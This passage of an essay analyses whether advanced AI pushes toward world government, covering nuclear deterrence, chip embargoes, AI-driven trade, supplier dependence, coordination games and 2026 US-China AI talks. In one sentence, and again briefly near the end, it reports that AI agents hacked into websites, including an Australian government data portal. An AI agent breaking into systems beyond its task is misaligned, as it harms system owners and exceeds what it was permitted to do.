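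Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe argue in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (2019) that as both sides invest more, the extra investment can help attackers at first and defenders later. For example, AI that finds software flaws initially gives hackers more ways in, but a defender with enough of it can find and fix nearly all the flaws first. If this is right, a leader's cyber advantage would be greatest early on and against countries with little AI of their own.

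Nuclear weapons are the largest obstacle to the advantage premise. Nine states have them, and several keep some on submarines. Forethought suggests that the project might disarm all other military powers without bloodshed, but even if the leader had a 95% chance of disarming each of the other eight nuclear states, its chance of disarming all of them would be only about 66%. If even one attempt failed, the leader could lose several cities. AI might make submarines easier to find, but the leader would have to be extremely confident in a method that it could never fully test in advance.

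### How others could stop the leader

Forethought accepts that other countries could preserve the balance of power by threatening war, or by withholding parts needed to make chips, until the leading country shared its model. Chip supply is a weakness for the United States because ASML, a Dutch company, is the only maker of the most advanced machines for printing chips, and TSMC in Taiwan makes most of the chips.

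An embargo would stop the leader from getting new chips, but the leader would keep the ones it had. Suppose its computing power would otherwise grow 4.5-fold a year, as that of the largest training runs has. An embargo would leave it with about half the computing power it would have had after six months, and about a ninetieth after three years. The chip supply is therefore a strong check on a slow explosion but only a weak one on a fast explosion. The Dutch and Taiwanese governments would also have to be willing to impose an embargo on a country that protects them.

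A threat of war can also fail because the other side doesn't believe it. Ferguson recalls Henry Kissinger's 1957 argument that the American threat to use strategic nuclear weapons was hard to believe because carrying it out risked Armageddon. A threat to start a nuclear war over a data centre would be just as hard to believe. A threat of sabotage is more credible, and *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, predicts that states will deter one another by threatening to disable any project that comes close to dominance. This works only if rivals see the danger in time. They can photograph a new data centre from space, but may not notice when the AI inside it starts making discoveries much faster.

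The premise that other countries won't act is thus most plausible if progress is both fast and secret. It becomes less plausible if people expect it to hold, because a country that believes it will soon be powerless has little to lose by acting early. Forethought recognises this and wants outsiders to receive large benefits and credible promises about their sovereignty.

Alliances can make a world government less likely or more likely. Several countries with different parts of the chip industry could refuse to supply a government that seemed to want domination. If they joined its project instead, they would give up that check, and Forethought expects such a consortium to face fewer outside threats than a single country would. The consortium would make a world government more likely, but that government would be better because each member could resist if another became authoritarian.

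### From dominance to government

A power that could dominate the world might not choose to govern it. The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949, and the philosopher Bertrand Russell suggested threatening the Soviet Union with war to make it accept international control of such weapons. The American government never made that threat. This is modest evidence that leaders do not always use an advantage while it lasts. But America had only about 50 bombs in 1948 and could not have occupied the Soviet Union with them. A power whose AI systems could also police and administer foreign countries would find conquest much easier, and might fear that a rival would be less restrained.

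Such a power might be content to stop anyone else from building superintelligence. Other countries would keep their own taxes, schools and courts, but would lose one very important policy choice. This arrangement would not quite meet Bostrom's definition of a singleton, which must also be able to control taxation and the allocation of territory. But a power that could enforce the ban everywhere could probably take control of both as well, so other countries would rely on its restraint.

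## Does AI integrate the world economy or divide it?

AI seems to encourage both globalisation and economic fragmentation. Trade in AI equipment is growing very fast, and AI may make other trade cheaper too. But governments are also restricting chip sales to their rivals and subsidising AI industries at home. Both trends can continue because total world trade can grow even while the two largest economies trade less with each other. A country that buys its AI chips and models abroad can also lose some control over its own affairs, even if no foreign power dominates it.

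### Cheaper translation, search and paperwork

A furniture maker in Portugal who wants to sell chairs to hotels in Japan has to find the hotels, write to them in Japanese, show that her chairs meet Japanese fire rules, complete the customs forms and book space on a ship. AI can make each of these steps cheaper. Most of them cost about the same for twenty chairs as for two thousand, so the savings matter most to small firms, many of which don't export because of such costs. Services could benefit even more because they don't need to be shipped.

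eBay provided an early measurement of what translation can do. After it introduced a new AI translation system in 2014, American sellers' exports to Spanish-speaking Latin America rose sharply on the platform, according to NBER's *AI Improves Translation, Facilitates International Trade* (2018). Brynjolfsson, Hui and Liu (2018), in *Does Machine Translation Affect International Trade?*, put the increase at 17.5%. The version that appeared in a journal, also called *Does Machine Translation Affect International Trade?* (2019), lowered the estimate to 10.9%. The new system was only about 7% more accurate than the old one, the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy reports, and the team ruled out other explanations such as extra advertising.

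Even the lower figure is large for such a modest improvement, and today's translation is far better. But eBay is a favourable case, because someone buying a second-hand camera mainly needs to understand the listing, whereas a hospital buying a scanner also needs a contract, a safety certificate and someone to repair it. Some buyers may also have switched to eBay from other foreign sellers, in which case total trade rose by less than trade on eBay.

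Later evidence on these channels is weaker. Global Trade Review's *AI could boost trade by nearly 40%* covers a survey of 158 firms by the World Trade Organization (WTO) and the International Chamber of Commerce. Firms that used AI reported that it helped their trade by improving efficiency, logistics and communication and by finding new customers. This supports the list of channels, but the survey is small and relies on firms' own impressions, so it cannot show how much the channels matter.

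The WTO's *World Trade Report 2025* projects that AI could raise global trade by 34–37% by 2040, compared with a world in which AI does not advance (Bacchetta, Bekkers and colleagues, *Harnessing AI for inclusive growth*, 2025). The increase would come from higher productivity and lower trade costs. The scenarios behind the range differ in how far poorer economies catch up with richer ones in policy and technology. World output would be 12–13% higher, so the ratio of trade to output would rise by about a fifth. For example, if exports would otherwise equal 30% of world output, they would equal about 36%.

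The WTO's narrow range of 34–37% leaves out much of the uncertainty, because it does not show what would happen without the open and predictable trading environment the WTO calls for. Shenglufashion's *2025 World Trade Report* (2025), a summary for the clothing trade, gives increases of around 40% for services that firms can deliver digitally, 30% for other services and 22–24% for manufacturing. These figures cannot average 34–37% on today's mix of trade, since goods make up about three-quarters of it. The ranking, with digital services at the top, is therefore more believable than the exact numbers.

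### The boom in AI hardware

So far, AI has raised trade mainly because companies are buying the equipment it runs on. Trade in semiconductors, servers and other "AI-enabling goods" grew by 16% in 2024, 31% in 2025 and 67% in the first half of 2026, according to AP's *WTO raises merchandise trade growth forecast to 3.9%* (2026). The Business Times' *WTO lifts goods trade forecast on AI boom but cuts services outlook* (2026) reports that these goods accounted for 47% of growth in the value of goods trade in that half-year. Their share of all goods trade reached 14.8%, roughly double its 2016–2023 level.

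Trade values make the boom look bigger than it is, because they rise with prices even when no more goods cross a border. In the first half of 2026, the value of goods trade rose by 15% but its volume by only 3.5%, according to Reuters' *WTO upgrades goods trade forecast as AI boom offsets Middle East disruption* (2026). The war with Iran had made energy more expensive, and the price of AI hardware had also risen. IANS's *AI boom splits world economy into winners, losers* (2026) quotes the International Monetary Fund (IMF) as saying that prices, more than volumes, drove the rise in net trade in AI hardware relative to world output.

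Still, the volume of trade is growing faster than output. The WTO expects trade in goods and services to grow by 3.7% in 2026 and 4.7% in 2027, while world output grows by 2.6% and 2.9%. Trade would grow about one and a half times as fast as output, compared with twice as fast from 1990 to 2008. This is somewhat short of hyper-globalisation as measured only by trade volumes, and two years are too few to establish a trend.

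The growth may also be temporary, because companies need fewer new chips once they have finished building their data centres, whereas the fall in translation costs lasts. According to Geo News' *Leaders weigh 'huge benefit', risks of AI for global economy* (2026), Silvana Tenreyro, the IMF's chief economist, said that world trade rose by 8.3% between 2023 and 2025 and would have risen by about 4.6% without AI-related products. If investors lost confidence in AI, much of that difference could disappear.

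Few countries take part in the boom directly. The ten largest traders of AI-enabling goods handled about 85% of exports and 80% of imports in 2025. IANS reports that Taiwan and South Korea supplied 62% of the net trade in AI computing hardware, while China and the United States accounted for more than 75% of net imports. The two rivals therefore rely heavily on the same suppliers. The IMF's *World Economic Outlook Update, July 2026* (2026) finds that AI demand is helping countries in the technology supply chain while war costs hurt energy importers.

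### Factories and office work that could come home

AI could also remove a reason to trade. A firm that makes shirts abroad saves on wages but has to pay for transport, tariffs and delays. If costs are otherwise the same, producing abroad is cheaper when

h(w − v) > t

where h is the hours of labour in each shirt, w is the hourly wage at home, v is the hourly wage abroad, and t is the extra cost of bringing a shirt home. Suppose a shirt takes one hour, wages are $25 and $5, and t is $4. The firm saves $20 on wages, so it produces abroad. If machines cut the work to six minutes, it saves only $2 and production should come home, a move usually called reshoring. AI could offset this by making logistics cheaper, but t would have to fall below $2.

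Low wages are only one reason to produce abroad. Adidas opened highly automated shoe factories in Germany and the United States, then announced in 2019 that it would close them and use some of the technology at its suppliers in Asia. Those suppliers were already close to makers of soles, fabrics and other parts. Factories abroad can automate too, and China now installs more than half of the world's new industrial robots.

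Studies of earlier robots found mixed effects on poorer countries. *Robots, Tasks, and Trade*, by Erhan Artuc, Paulo Bastos and Bob Rijkers, found that robots in rich countries' industries increased imports from poorer countries, probably because firms that become more productive expand and need more parts. Marius Faber's *Robots and Reshoring* (2020) found that American robots reduced employment in the parts of Mexico most exposed to competition from them. These findings can both be true, because some towns can lose business even when total imports grow. Neither study covers current AI, which could automate tasks that older robots could not.

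Companies can move office work back to their own countries more easily than clothing production, because an AI agent can replace a call centre without a new building. Hui, Reshef and Zhou found that freelancers in occupations highly exposed to AI lost work and income after the release of ChatGPT and AI image generators, and that a strong record did not protect them (cited in Marciniak, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation*). Many freelancers work for clients abroad, so this probably reduced some trade in services. However, Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond studied an AI assistant that helped customer-support workers, most of whom were in the Philippines. Such assistants can make offshore workers more attractive to employers, although AI agents could later replace them.

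Trade statistics do not yet show a collapse. Global Times' *WTO raises 2026 global merchandise trade growth forecast to 3.9 pct* (2026) reports that exports of digitally delivered services remained resilient in the first half of 2026. The WTO cut its forecast for services mainly because war had raised the cost of aviation fuel. But the sellers could change even if the total stays steady. If a London bank replaces a call centre in Manila with an American AI agent, it still imports a service, but the money goes to California. Trade would fall only if the bank ran a model on its own computers.

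Countries that lose such work could still gain from AI overall. *AI Meets Trade*, which covers members of the OECD and the G20, estimates that AI will add 0.1–0.95 percentage points to annual growth in real income per head over the next decade. Countries that adopt AI slowly can benefit from cheaper imports made with it. *The Global Impact of AI* (Cerutti, Garcia Pascual and colleagues, 2025) finds that AI could raise growth more than twice as much in advanced economies as in low-income ones. A poor country could therefore become richer because of AI and still fall further behind advanced economies.

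### Chip controls and AI nationalism

Since October 2022, the United States has restricted exports to China of the most advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them, although it has changed the limits several times. China has restricted exports of gallium, germanium and rare earths, which electronics manufacturers need. Chip controls reduce trade directly and give Chinese firms a reason to develop chips they would otherwise have bought. Once those firms have their own chips and the software to run on them, they may not go back to American suppliers even if the United States lifts the controls.

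Despite the controls, China was one of the two largest net importers of AI hardware in 2025, though that category presumably includes many chips the controls do not cover. China therefore still depends on foreign hardware, and its government has good reason to want to depend on it less.

The trade-policy scholar Susan Ariel Aaronson distinguishes policies that advance a country's own AI from "AI nationalism", which hampers the production of or trade in foreign AI, whether or not the government intends this. A grant to train a model in Estonian would advance domestic AI, while a ban on foreign models in Estonian ministries would be AI nationalism. A government can also hold back foreign developers by limiting their access to data, capital, expertise or computing power. Aaronson warns that such policies may backfire and could divide the world into AI haves and have-nots.

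The distinction is useful, but a subsidy can serve both purposes if it is large enough to drive foreign firms from the market. Even a programme that harms nobody abroad may be a poor use of money. The IMF's *World Economic Outlook, October 2025* (2025) finds that industrial policy can help start an industry, but that bringing production home can keep consumer prices high for a long time. It can also lower a country's overall productivity by drawing resources away from other sectors.

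Data-localisation rules require companies to keep certain data inside a country. India, for example, has required this for payment data since 2018. Such rules can make it harder to train a model on data from many countries. But a foreign cloud company can often comply by building a local data centre with imported chips, which reduces the flow of data across the border but increases the flow of hardware and investment. National computing programmes may have a similar effect. If ten governments each build a cluster instead of sharing two, they will probably import more chips. Some of the hardware boom may therefore result from economic fragmentation, so the boom doesn't prove that the world economy is becoming more integrated.

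A better test is whether trade is shifting away from rivals. Reuters reports that American imports from China fell by 29% in 2025. China's share of American imports was 9.3%, down from more than 20% before the trade disputes of 2018. Tariffs on ordinary goods probably explain much more of this fall than AI does. According to a summary by eTrade for all (2026), the WTO found in March 2026 that the gap between trade within blocs and trade between them had widened again. By October, the WTO found that the gap was no longer widening, although the United States and China were still moving apart in trade.

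This looks more like a separation of two countries than of two complete blocs. A study published by SUERF, a network of financial economists, also found that trade between the United States and China fell between 2015 and 2023, while both traded more with the rest of the world. Trade statistics may also overstate the separation. If a factory in Vietnam assembles Chinese parts and sells the product to an American shop, customs data show a Vietnamese export.

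### Countries that trade with both sides

A country in Vietnam's position might even gain from the division. Eichengreen, Cui and colleagues (2026) argue in *AI in a Fragmenting World* that fragmentation slows the spread of AI by raising trade costs, restricting technology and data, splitting up digital services, and reducing cross-border investment and collaboration. But a "connector", a country that keeps its links with several partners, can attract business that used to pass directly between the rivals. They conclude that a connector could do better than it would have done without fragmentation.

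This is possible because rivals that trade freely with each other have little need for a connector as an intermediary. In the table's example, each border adds a percentage to the cost of an AI server, and a server sent through the connector incurs that added cost at two borders.

| Fragmentation | Extra cost of direct trade | Extra cost per border via the connector | Total extra cost via the connector | Most the connector could charge, as a share of the original price |
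|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2% | 2% | 4% | Nothing |
| Moderate | 30% | 10% | 21% | 9% |
| Extreme | 60% | 30% | 69% | Nothing |

Under moderate fragmentation, the indirect route saves 9% of the server's original price, and the connector can keep some of that saving. If both sides also penalise trade with the connector, the advantage disappears.

*Global Reallocation of Capital in the Era of Geo-Economic Fragmentation* (2026) estimates how much connector countries gain in a model with a US-aligned bloc, a China-aligned bloc and a connector bloc. A country counts as a connector if its geopolitical distance from each of the other two blocs is smaller than the distance between them. Under moderate fragmentation, connectors gain the equivalent of 0.35–0.72% of lifetime consumption, or $70–144 a year for a household that spends $20,000 a year. The gain is largest at intermediate levels of fragmentation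 and shrinks as the blocs close themselves off further.

Such a gain is small compared with what a country could lose by adopting AI slowly. If AI adds 0.95 percentage points a year to one country's growth and 0.1 to another's, the two ends of the range in *AI Meets Trade*, the difference in income is about 9% after ten years. Neutrality is therefore worth having only if a country keeps its access to good AI. Eichengreen and his colleagues, who look especially at the Middle East, North Africa, Afghanistan and Pakistan, similarly argue that diversified links are not enough, and that those countries would also have to lower trade costs for AI and build their own capacity to use it.

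Investment data partly support the theory. *Connector Economies in a Fragmenting World* (2025) found that after early 2022, foreign direct investment between distant blocs fell by 30% relative to investment within blocs, while investment in connectors kept pace with investment within blocs. Connectors therefore avoided this relative decline, but the data do not show that they did better than they would have in an undivided world.

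Their position may also depend on whether both sides tolerate it. Aiyar and Ohnsorge (2024), in *'Connector' countries in a geoeconomically fragmented world*, argue that countries that link the blocs along a supply chain may come under growing political pressure, while those that trade with many markets may be more resilient. A data centre in Malaysia that rents American chips to Chinese developers is more exposed, because the United States can stop the arrangement by tightening its rules. A country that sells its own software to both sides is harder to pressure. Tariffs seem a poor way to become a connector, since *Geoeconomic Fragmentation and "Connector" Countries* finds that countries with higher tariffs tend to be less connected.

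### Rodrik's trilemma

This trade does not necessarily take policy choices away from governments, but very deep integration might. Rodrik describes a trilemma in which a country cannot fully combine such integration with both national sovereignty and democracy, because deep integration requires similar rules everywhere and voters in different countries want different rules. *Taming globalization*, a review of his book on the subject in Issues in Science and Technology, sets out the combinations that remain possible.

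| What countries keep | What they give up | Closest example |
|---|---|---|
| National sovereignty and democracy | Deep integration | Western countries after 1945, which limited flows of capital |
| National sovereignty and deep integration | Democratic control of economic policy | The gold standard before 1914 |
| Democracy and deep integration | Much of their national sovereignty | The EU, in part |

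Under the gold standard, a government might have to raise interest rates during a recession to protect its currency. This was easier when many of the people who lost their jobs could not vote. After 1945, governments that answered to all adults wanted more freedom to fight unemployment, so they controlled capital more tightly.

In *A New Trilemma Haunts the World Economy*, Rodrik recalls that in 2000 he expected governments to try to reassert their sovereignty for a time, but the nation state to give way in the long run. Export controls and national AI programmes fit the short-term part of this forecast well. They support the long-run part much less, since governments that are taking powers back may keep them.

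*The Political-Economy Trilemma* tests whether globalisation, sovereignty and democracy compete, using indexes for 139 countries from 1975 to 2016. If they do, a weighted sum of the three should stay roughly constant, so that a gain in one comes with a loss in another. This pattern appeared in developing countries. In industrialised countries, it appeared only between globalisation and sovereignty, possibly because most of these countries were stable democracies throughout, so democracy varied too little for the test to detect a trade-off. The result supports a trade-off, but it can't show how much integration a particular country could accept before losing control of a particular policy.

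The former Turkish economy minister Kemal Dervis (2017) objects that governments above and below the nation state make the trilemma less binding. A city can run its own schools democratically even if its country has handed trade policy to the EU. The economist Thomas Palley (2020) prefers to ask how much policy space a country has left, and he treats globalisation as a political project that elites are responsible for. His question is more useful for AI because it can be applied to one policy at a time.

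### Is this a second hyper-globalisation?

Perrone argues in Social Europe that AI is producing hyper-globalisation. He draws on the sociologist Hartmut Rosa, who thinks the speed of exchange distinguishes present-day globalisation. According to Perrone, laws on technology, logistics, finance and investment are under pressure to help companies move faster, while many people treat environmental assessments, labour protection and consultation with indigenous peoples as mere delays. His best example is a recent US-EU initiative on critical minerals, which expects participants to speed up, streamline or shorten their permit procedures.

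If such commitments stop a government from protecting a river or consulting the people who live beside it, they meet Rodrik's definition. But a government that shortens its procedures because it wants the mine has made its own policy choice, even if local people oppose the result.

Two cases described by Marciniak suggest that governments can still impose conditions on the AI industry. Data centres used 22% of Ireland's electricity in 2024, and the regulator now requires new ones to provide enough generation or storage to match their maximum demand. In Chile, a court partly annulled the approval of a Google data centre in 2024 because the assessment had not considered how climate change would affect the local aquifer. Google withdrew its design and announced a new one with air cooling, which uses less water.

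These cases seriously weaken the claim that speed now overrides environmental and democratic limits, but they may not be typical. Ireland already had many data centres, so it was in a position to set strict rules. A poorer country competing for its first one might waive the same rules. A fair test would compare what countries require of data centres before and after they begin competing for them. If the requirements steadily converge on the weakest, Perrone's thesis will be much more plausible.

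Export controls fit Perrone's thesis less well. Governments use them to slow exchange deliberately, and have kept them despite opposition from companies that wanted to sell more chips. Perrone acknowledges that parts of the world economy are fragmenting, but he says too little about why faster movement elsewhere should matter more. AI currently seems to be increasing trade in hardware and perhaps speeding up data flows, without generally reducing the policy choices open to national governments.

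### Integration and dependence on one supplier

Some governments may still lose choices because they rely on a few foreign companies for AI, even with very little trade. Suppose one country spends 2% of its GDP on foreign AI services, divided equally among five suppliers, and another spends 0.2%, all with one. The first is more integrated, but the second is more dependent. Taagepera's effective number, which he used to count states, can also count suppliers. The first country has five effective suppliers and the second has one. But if all five are American, a single order from the US government could stop them all, so the first country also has only one effective supplier with respect to that risk.

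How hard it is to switch suppliers matters as much as how many there are. In 2025, the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court reportedly lost access to his Microsoft email account after the United States sanctioned him. Microsoft denied that it had stopped serving the court. The court later decided to move to German open-source office software, which was inconvenient but possible. A tax office that had replaced half its staff with a foreign AI system might find it much harder to switch, because the people who knew how to do the work would have left.

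Most governments could replace a foreign model fairly quickly today, since the best open models are less than a year behind the best closed ones. Marciniak points out that open models, smaller models and rented computing power make the market more competitive but do not remove the dependence on advanced chips and very large cloud companies. A government that downloads a model still needs chips to run it, although chips it already owns will keep working if the supplier cuts it off.

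A supplier can also influence policy by withholding a product. In 2024, Meta said it would not release a new AI model in the EU because of uncertainty about European regulation. The EU kept its rules, and Europeans could use other models. A small country with only one adequate supplier might have changed its rules to get the model. Its voters would then have lost a policy choice because their country depended on a foreign company, much as Swiss voters did over immigration quotas.

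Such dependence can therefore qualify as hyper-globalisation, but it differs from the kind Rodrik had in mind. Trade treaties bind many countries to published rules, and a government can often challenge a violation. A dominant supplier, however, can set different terms for each customer and change them at will, and its own government can force it to do so. Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman call states' use of such control "weaponised interdependence". Raising trade barriers could make the problem worse by leaving a country with fewer suppliers. Buying from companies in several countries would mean more trade but leave the government freer to refuse any one supplier's terms.

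## Do the dangers of AI lead to global rules?

A government that relies on one foreign supplier can lose policy choices it never agreed to give up. Governments may also give up choices on purpose, by agreeing to global rules, if AI creates dangers that none of them can deal with alone.

Spillover premise: Some harms from AI cross borders.

Insufficiency premise: No state can prevent these harms alone.

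Response premise: States that cannot prevent a harm alone will hand the job to a higher authority.

Conclusion: Authority over AI moves upward, eventually to global bodies.

The premise that AI's dangers spill across borders is hard to dispute. OpenAI has acknowledged that its AI agents hacked into websites, including an Australian government data portal, according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2016), in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, consider the extreme case of a "doomsday device" that is cheap and easy to build once invented. They also worry that developers competing to be first will neglect safety, and that countries with strict rules will lose business to countries with lax ones.

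Whether a state can prevent a harm alone depends on how many places the harm could come from. Suppose each of the 193 members of the United Nations has a 99% chance of stopping anyone on its territory from building a doomsday device. The chance that all of them succeed is 0.99¹⁹³, or about 14%. If only ten countries had the necessary equipment, the chance would be about 90%.

Very few countries can currently build the most capable AI models, and American companies lead the field, so an American law could by itself delay the most dangerous systems until developers elsewhere caught up. ChinaTalk estimates that this might take Chinese developers a little over a year without American models to copy. The premise that national laws are insufficient is therefore false for the next year or so and probably true after that.

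### What a single authority could solve

Bostrom lists four problems that a singleton could solve but that may be unsolvable in a world of many independent powers. Two of them are arms races and a race to colonise space that uses up resources everyone could have shared. The others are extreme inequality, which might arise if one state gained a decisive lead and took most of the world's wealth, and competition that slowly pushes civilisation towards a terrible outcome.

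A singleton could solve these problems, but it might choose not to. Inequality is especially awkward, because a state with a decisive lead could form a singleton itself. Bostrom replies that people could create one in advance and share the benefits more fairly, but that works only if they act before anyone has the lead.

Bostrom warns that a bad singleton would have no neighbours to overtake or embarrass it. Narrower global rules have the same problem. If one world body licensed every AI model and its safety tests missed a danger, no country would be running different tests that might catch it. If the body were too strict about medical AI, nobody could point to a country with looser rules where patients did better. Bostrom suggests that a good singleton might choose to keep a variety of societies within it, which would help, but only for as long as the singleton allowed it.

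### Why useful rules may not come

The response premise is the weakest part of the argument, because a rule that would benefit every country can still fail to appear. A simple model explains why. It needs three symbols:

- n is the number of countries.
- b is what a country gains by rushing its AI development.
- c is the harm that its rush does to each country, including itself.

A country gains from rushing if b is more than c, but the world loses if b is less than nc. Global rules would therefore help whenever

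c < b < nc

Suppose n is 10, b is 3 and c is 1. Each country gets 3 − 10 = −7 if all ten rush and 0 if they all hold back. But a country that rushes while the other nine hold back gets 3 − 1 = 2, so the agreement survives only if the expected penalty for cheating is more than 2. If inspectors catch half of all cheats, the penalty has to be more than 4.

An agreement can be worthwhile without including every country. Four countries that hold back together each give up 3 and avoid 4 in harm, so they end up at −6 instead of −7 even if the other six keep rushing. But the six outsiders do better, at −3, so every country would prefer that others hold back. In a military race, the temptation to keep rushing is stronger than in this example, because falling behind the outsiders is itself dangerous.

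The 1987 agreement to phase out CFCs, the chemicals that damage the ozone layer, overcame this problem. Companies were developing substitutes, which made CFCs less valuable. Members restricted trade in CFCs with non-members, and rich countries later helped poorer ones pay for the change. Every member of the United Nations eventually joined. AI is a much harder case because nobody has a safe substitute with the same economic and military advantages.

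Nuclear weapons are a closer comparison. In 1946, a year after Hiroshima, the United States proposed an international authority to control all dangerous nuclear activity. The Soviet Union refused, partly because the Americans would have kept their bombs until the system was in place. If a country that leads in AI made a similar offer, its rivals could easily refuse too.

Bostrom expects support for a singleton to grow if the dangers become more obvious, and thinks a catastrophe could speed this up. He notes that the League of Nations and the United Nations both grew out of world wars. But the United States never joined the League, and any of five countries can veto the Security Council's main decisions. Covid killed many millions of people, yet the pandemic agreement of 2025 gives the World Health Organization no power to order lockdowns or change any country's laws. Catastrophes seem to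 lead to new international bodies, but the strongest members can ignore most of them.

### Three ways to restrain competition

A single authority isn't the only thing that can restrain competition. Assadi, in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, begins with the spread of farming. Farmers could feed more people from the same land than hunter-gatherers could, so they tended to win fights over it, even though early farmers were more malnourished and more diseased. Nearly everyone ended up farming without anyone having chosen this. Assadi calls a future that competition produces in this way, and that almost nobody would have chosen, an "evolutionary future". Any of three conditions might prevent one:

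- World government: one authority has a monopoly on force and can ban practices that help in competition but that people do not want.
- Strong multilateral coordination: separate states agree not to use such practices and keep one another to the agreement.
- Strong defensive advantage: communities can defend themselves so easily that they can ignore what their competitors do.

Only world government needs a single authority, because its bans rest on its monopoly on force. Under multilateral coordination, the members enforce the rules themselves. With a strong enough defence, nobody has to enforce anything. Before ocean-going ships, for example, the people of the Andaman Islands could keep hunting and gathering because farmers couldn't reach them.

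Assadi's best example of coordination comes from the political scientist Elinor Ostrom, who studied the fishers of Alanya in Turkey. In the 1970s the fishers limited the number of licences and divided the sea into numbered spots, far enough apart that boats did not interfere with each other. They drew lots for starting spots and moved along by one each day, so everyone got a turn at the best ones. They enforced these rules themselves.

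The example shows that coordination can work without a ruler, but Alanya had only about a hundred fishers, and a man who took someone else's place would meet the person he had cheated, while a government could train a forbidden model in secret. International bodies can do only a little about this. The International Atomic Energy Agency helps countries with civilian nuclear power and withholds that help from those it finds trying to build weapons, but North Korea still tested a bomb in 2006.

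Technology might make agreements easier to keep. Assadi cites a proposal that countries should pay large deposits when they sign environmental treaties and lose the money if they cheat. In the model with ten countries, a deposit of more than 4 would be enough to deter cheating if inspectors caught half the cheats. Someone would have to hold the deposits, though, and a country might not trust a bank in its rival's territory.

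Inspection software has a similar weakness. In a 2015 programming contest, entrants had to write a program for checking nuclear warheads that looked sound to experts but was secretly rigged. The winning program could accept an object with very little nuclear material as a real warhead, so a country could claim credit for dismantling weapons it had kept. AI may help cheats write such programs as well as help inspectors detect them.

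Assadi turns the three conditions into a lower bound on the probability of an evolutionary future:

P(evolutionary future) ≥ P(no world government) × P(no coordination, given no world government) × P(no defensive advantage, given neither)

Assadi does not argue for particular numbers, but if they were 80%, 50% and 75%, the bound would be 30%. Raising the chance of coordination from 50% to 75% would halve the bound. The chance of world government would have to rise from 20% to 60% to have the same effect. People who fear a bad singleton therefore have an alternative, if coordination between states can be made strong enough.

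### A joint project run by democracies

Forethought thinks the first project to build AGI might become a world government through its technological lead. In that case, it would prefer the project to be run by a coalition of democracies rather than a single country, because the members could restrain one another, making the government less likely to turn bad. It does not claim that a coalition project would be desirable all things considered.

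The arrangement would be temporary, with a binding agreement to renegotiate it after a set number of years. Forethought argues that people will design a better world government after more thought and with advanced AI to help them. Forethought's precedent is Intelsat, an international satellite organisation founded in 1964 under interim rules. The United States began with about 61% of the votes, but the permanent agreement that took effect in 1973 limited any member to 40%.

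Intelsat is an encouraging precedent, but satellites did not give the United States the power to dominate its partners. In Assadi's example, two countries agree that one of them would have a 60% chance of winning a war, so they give it 60% of the disputed resources. That country can then use those resources to demand more. If one member of an AGI project became much stronger during the interim period, it could do the same when the members renegotiated.

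Forethought also wants each country to have a fixed share of the votes, weighted roughly by population. It rejects one country, one vote because small countries would have far too much power. A country of 3.4 million people would have 100 times as much voting power per person as the United States. Forethought says around 100 countries would have at least that advantage, but only about 60 members of the United Nations are that small. The objection is still a good one, and the United States would be unlikely to join under one country, one vote.

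If votes were proportional to current population, a country might use advanced AI to increase its population very quickly, for example by creating digital citizens, and so take control. Fixed shares prevent this, but Forethought admits that they could eventually become very unfair if populations changed greatly for other reasons.

A member's share of the vote can also be a misleading measure of its power. Suppose three members have 50, 49 and 1 votes, and decisions need 51. The member with one vote is as powerful as the member with 49, because either can give the largest member the extra vote it needs. The Shapley value, the rule that divided the café chain's proceeds, gives the largest member two-thirds of the power and the others a sixth each. If the largest member had 51 votes, it would have all the power. A coalition can therefore restrain the United States only if American votes alone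 cannot carry a decision. Even then, the votes will mean little if one member hosts all the data centres and can seize them.

The case for excluding non-democracies from an AGI project is mixed. Forethought argues that global democratic control is probably infeasible and might increase the risk of authoritarian rule. It cites a survey of 24 countries in which 64% of people said rule by a strong leader or the military would be a good way to govern their country, compared with 31% in the countries most likely to join the project. The survey gives some reason for caution, but people's views on national government are weak evidence of how they would want an AGI project to be run.

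Forethought also claims that most of the gain in moral diversity comes from moving from one ruler to a hundred million voters, an increase of eight orders of magnitude. Including the whole world would add only one or two more. This is unconvincing because citizens of rich democracies are not a random sample of humanity. On questions such as how to share the profits of AI with poor countries, their interests differ sharply from those of the people left out.

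### What governments did in 2026

The United States and China have agreed to talk about AI, but have not given anyone authority over it. During Xi Jinping's state visit in September, they agreed to hold a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and set up a channel for reporting incidents, according to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng led the first round, and UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場* reports that the governments set the next for 27 November. Bessent said he expected the two countries to exchange good practices for testing advanced models before release, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

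If American AI agents accidentally broke into Chinese infrastructure, as OpenAI's agents did elsewhere, the incident channel could give Washington a quick way to explain that it had not ordered an attack. But EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) notes that public statements do not specify who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. Unless the two sides agree on what counts as an incident, each can decide that an embarrassing accident at home does not qualify.

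Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that, according to Bessent, they agreed that no major military operation should begin without a human involved. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks included this agreement. China's account called for keeping AI under human control but mentioned no specific limits on military systems, according to Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*. Biden and Xi had already agreed in 2024 that humans must decide on any use of nuclear weapons.

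The new understanding covers many more weapons, but it may require very little. A general who approves a whole campaign in the morning and then lets software choose every target that day has arguably been involved. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance.

These dangers also give governments a reason to compete harder. Bessent called the American technological lead the best defence against dangerous Chinese models, and the United States tightened its chip restrictions in the week of the summit. Trump told the other leaders there that his country opposes "any form of globalist regulation", according to The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026). Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, quoted in The Straits Times, considers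 an arms-control treaty for AI very unlikely for the foreseeable future.

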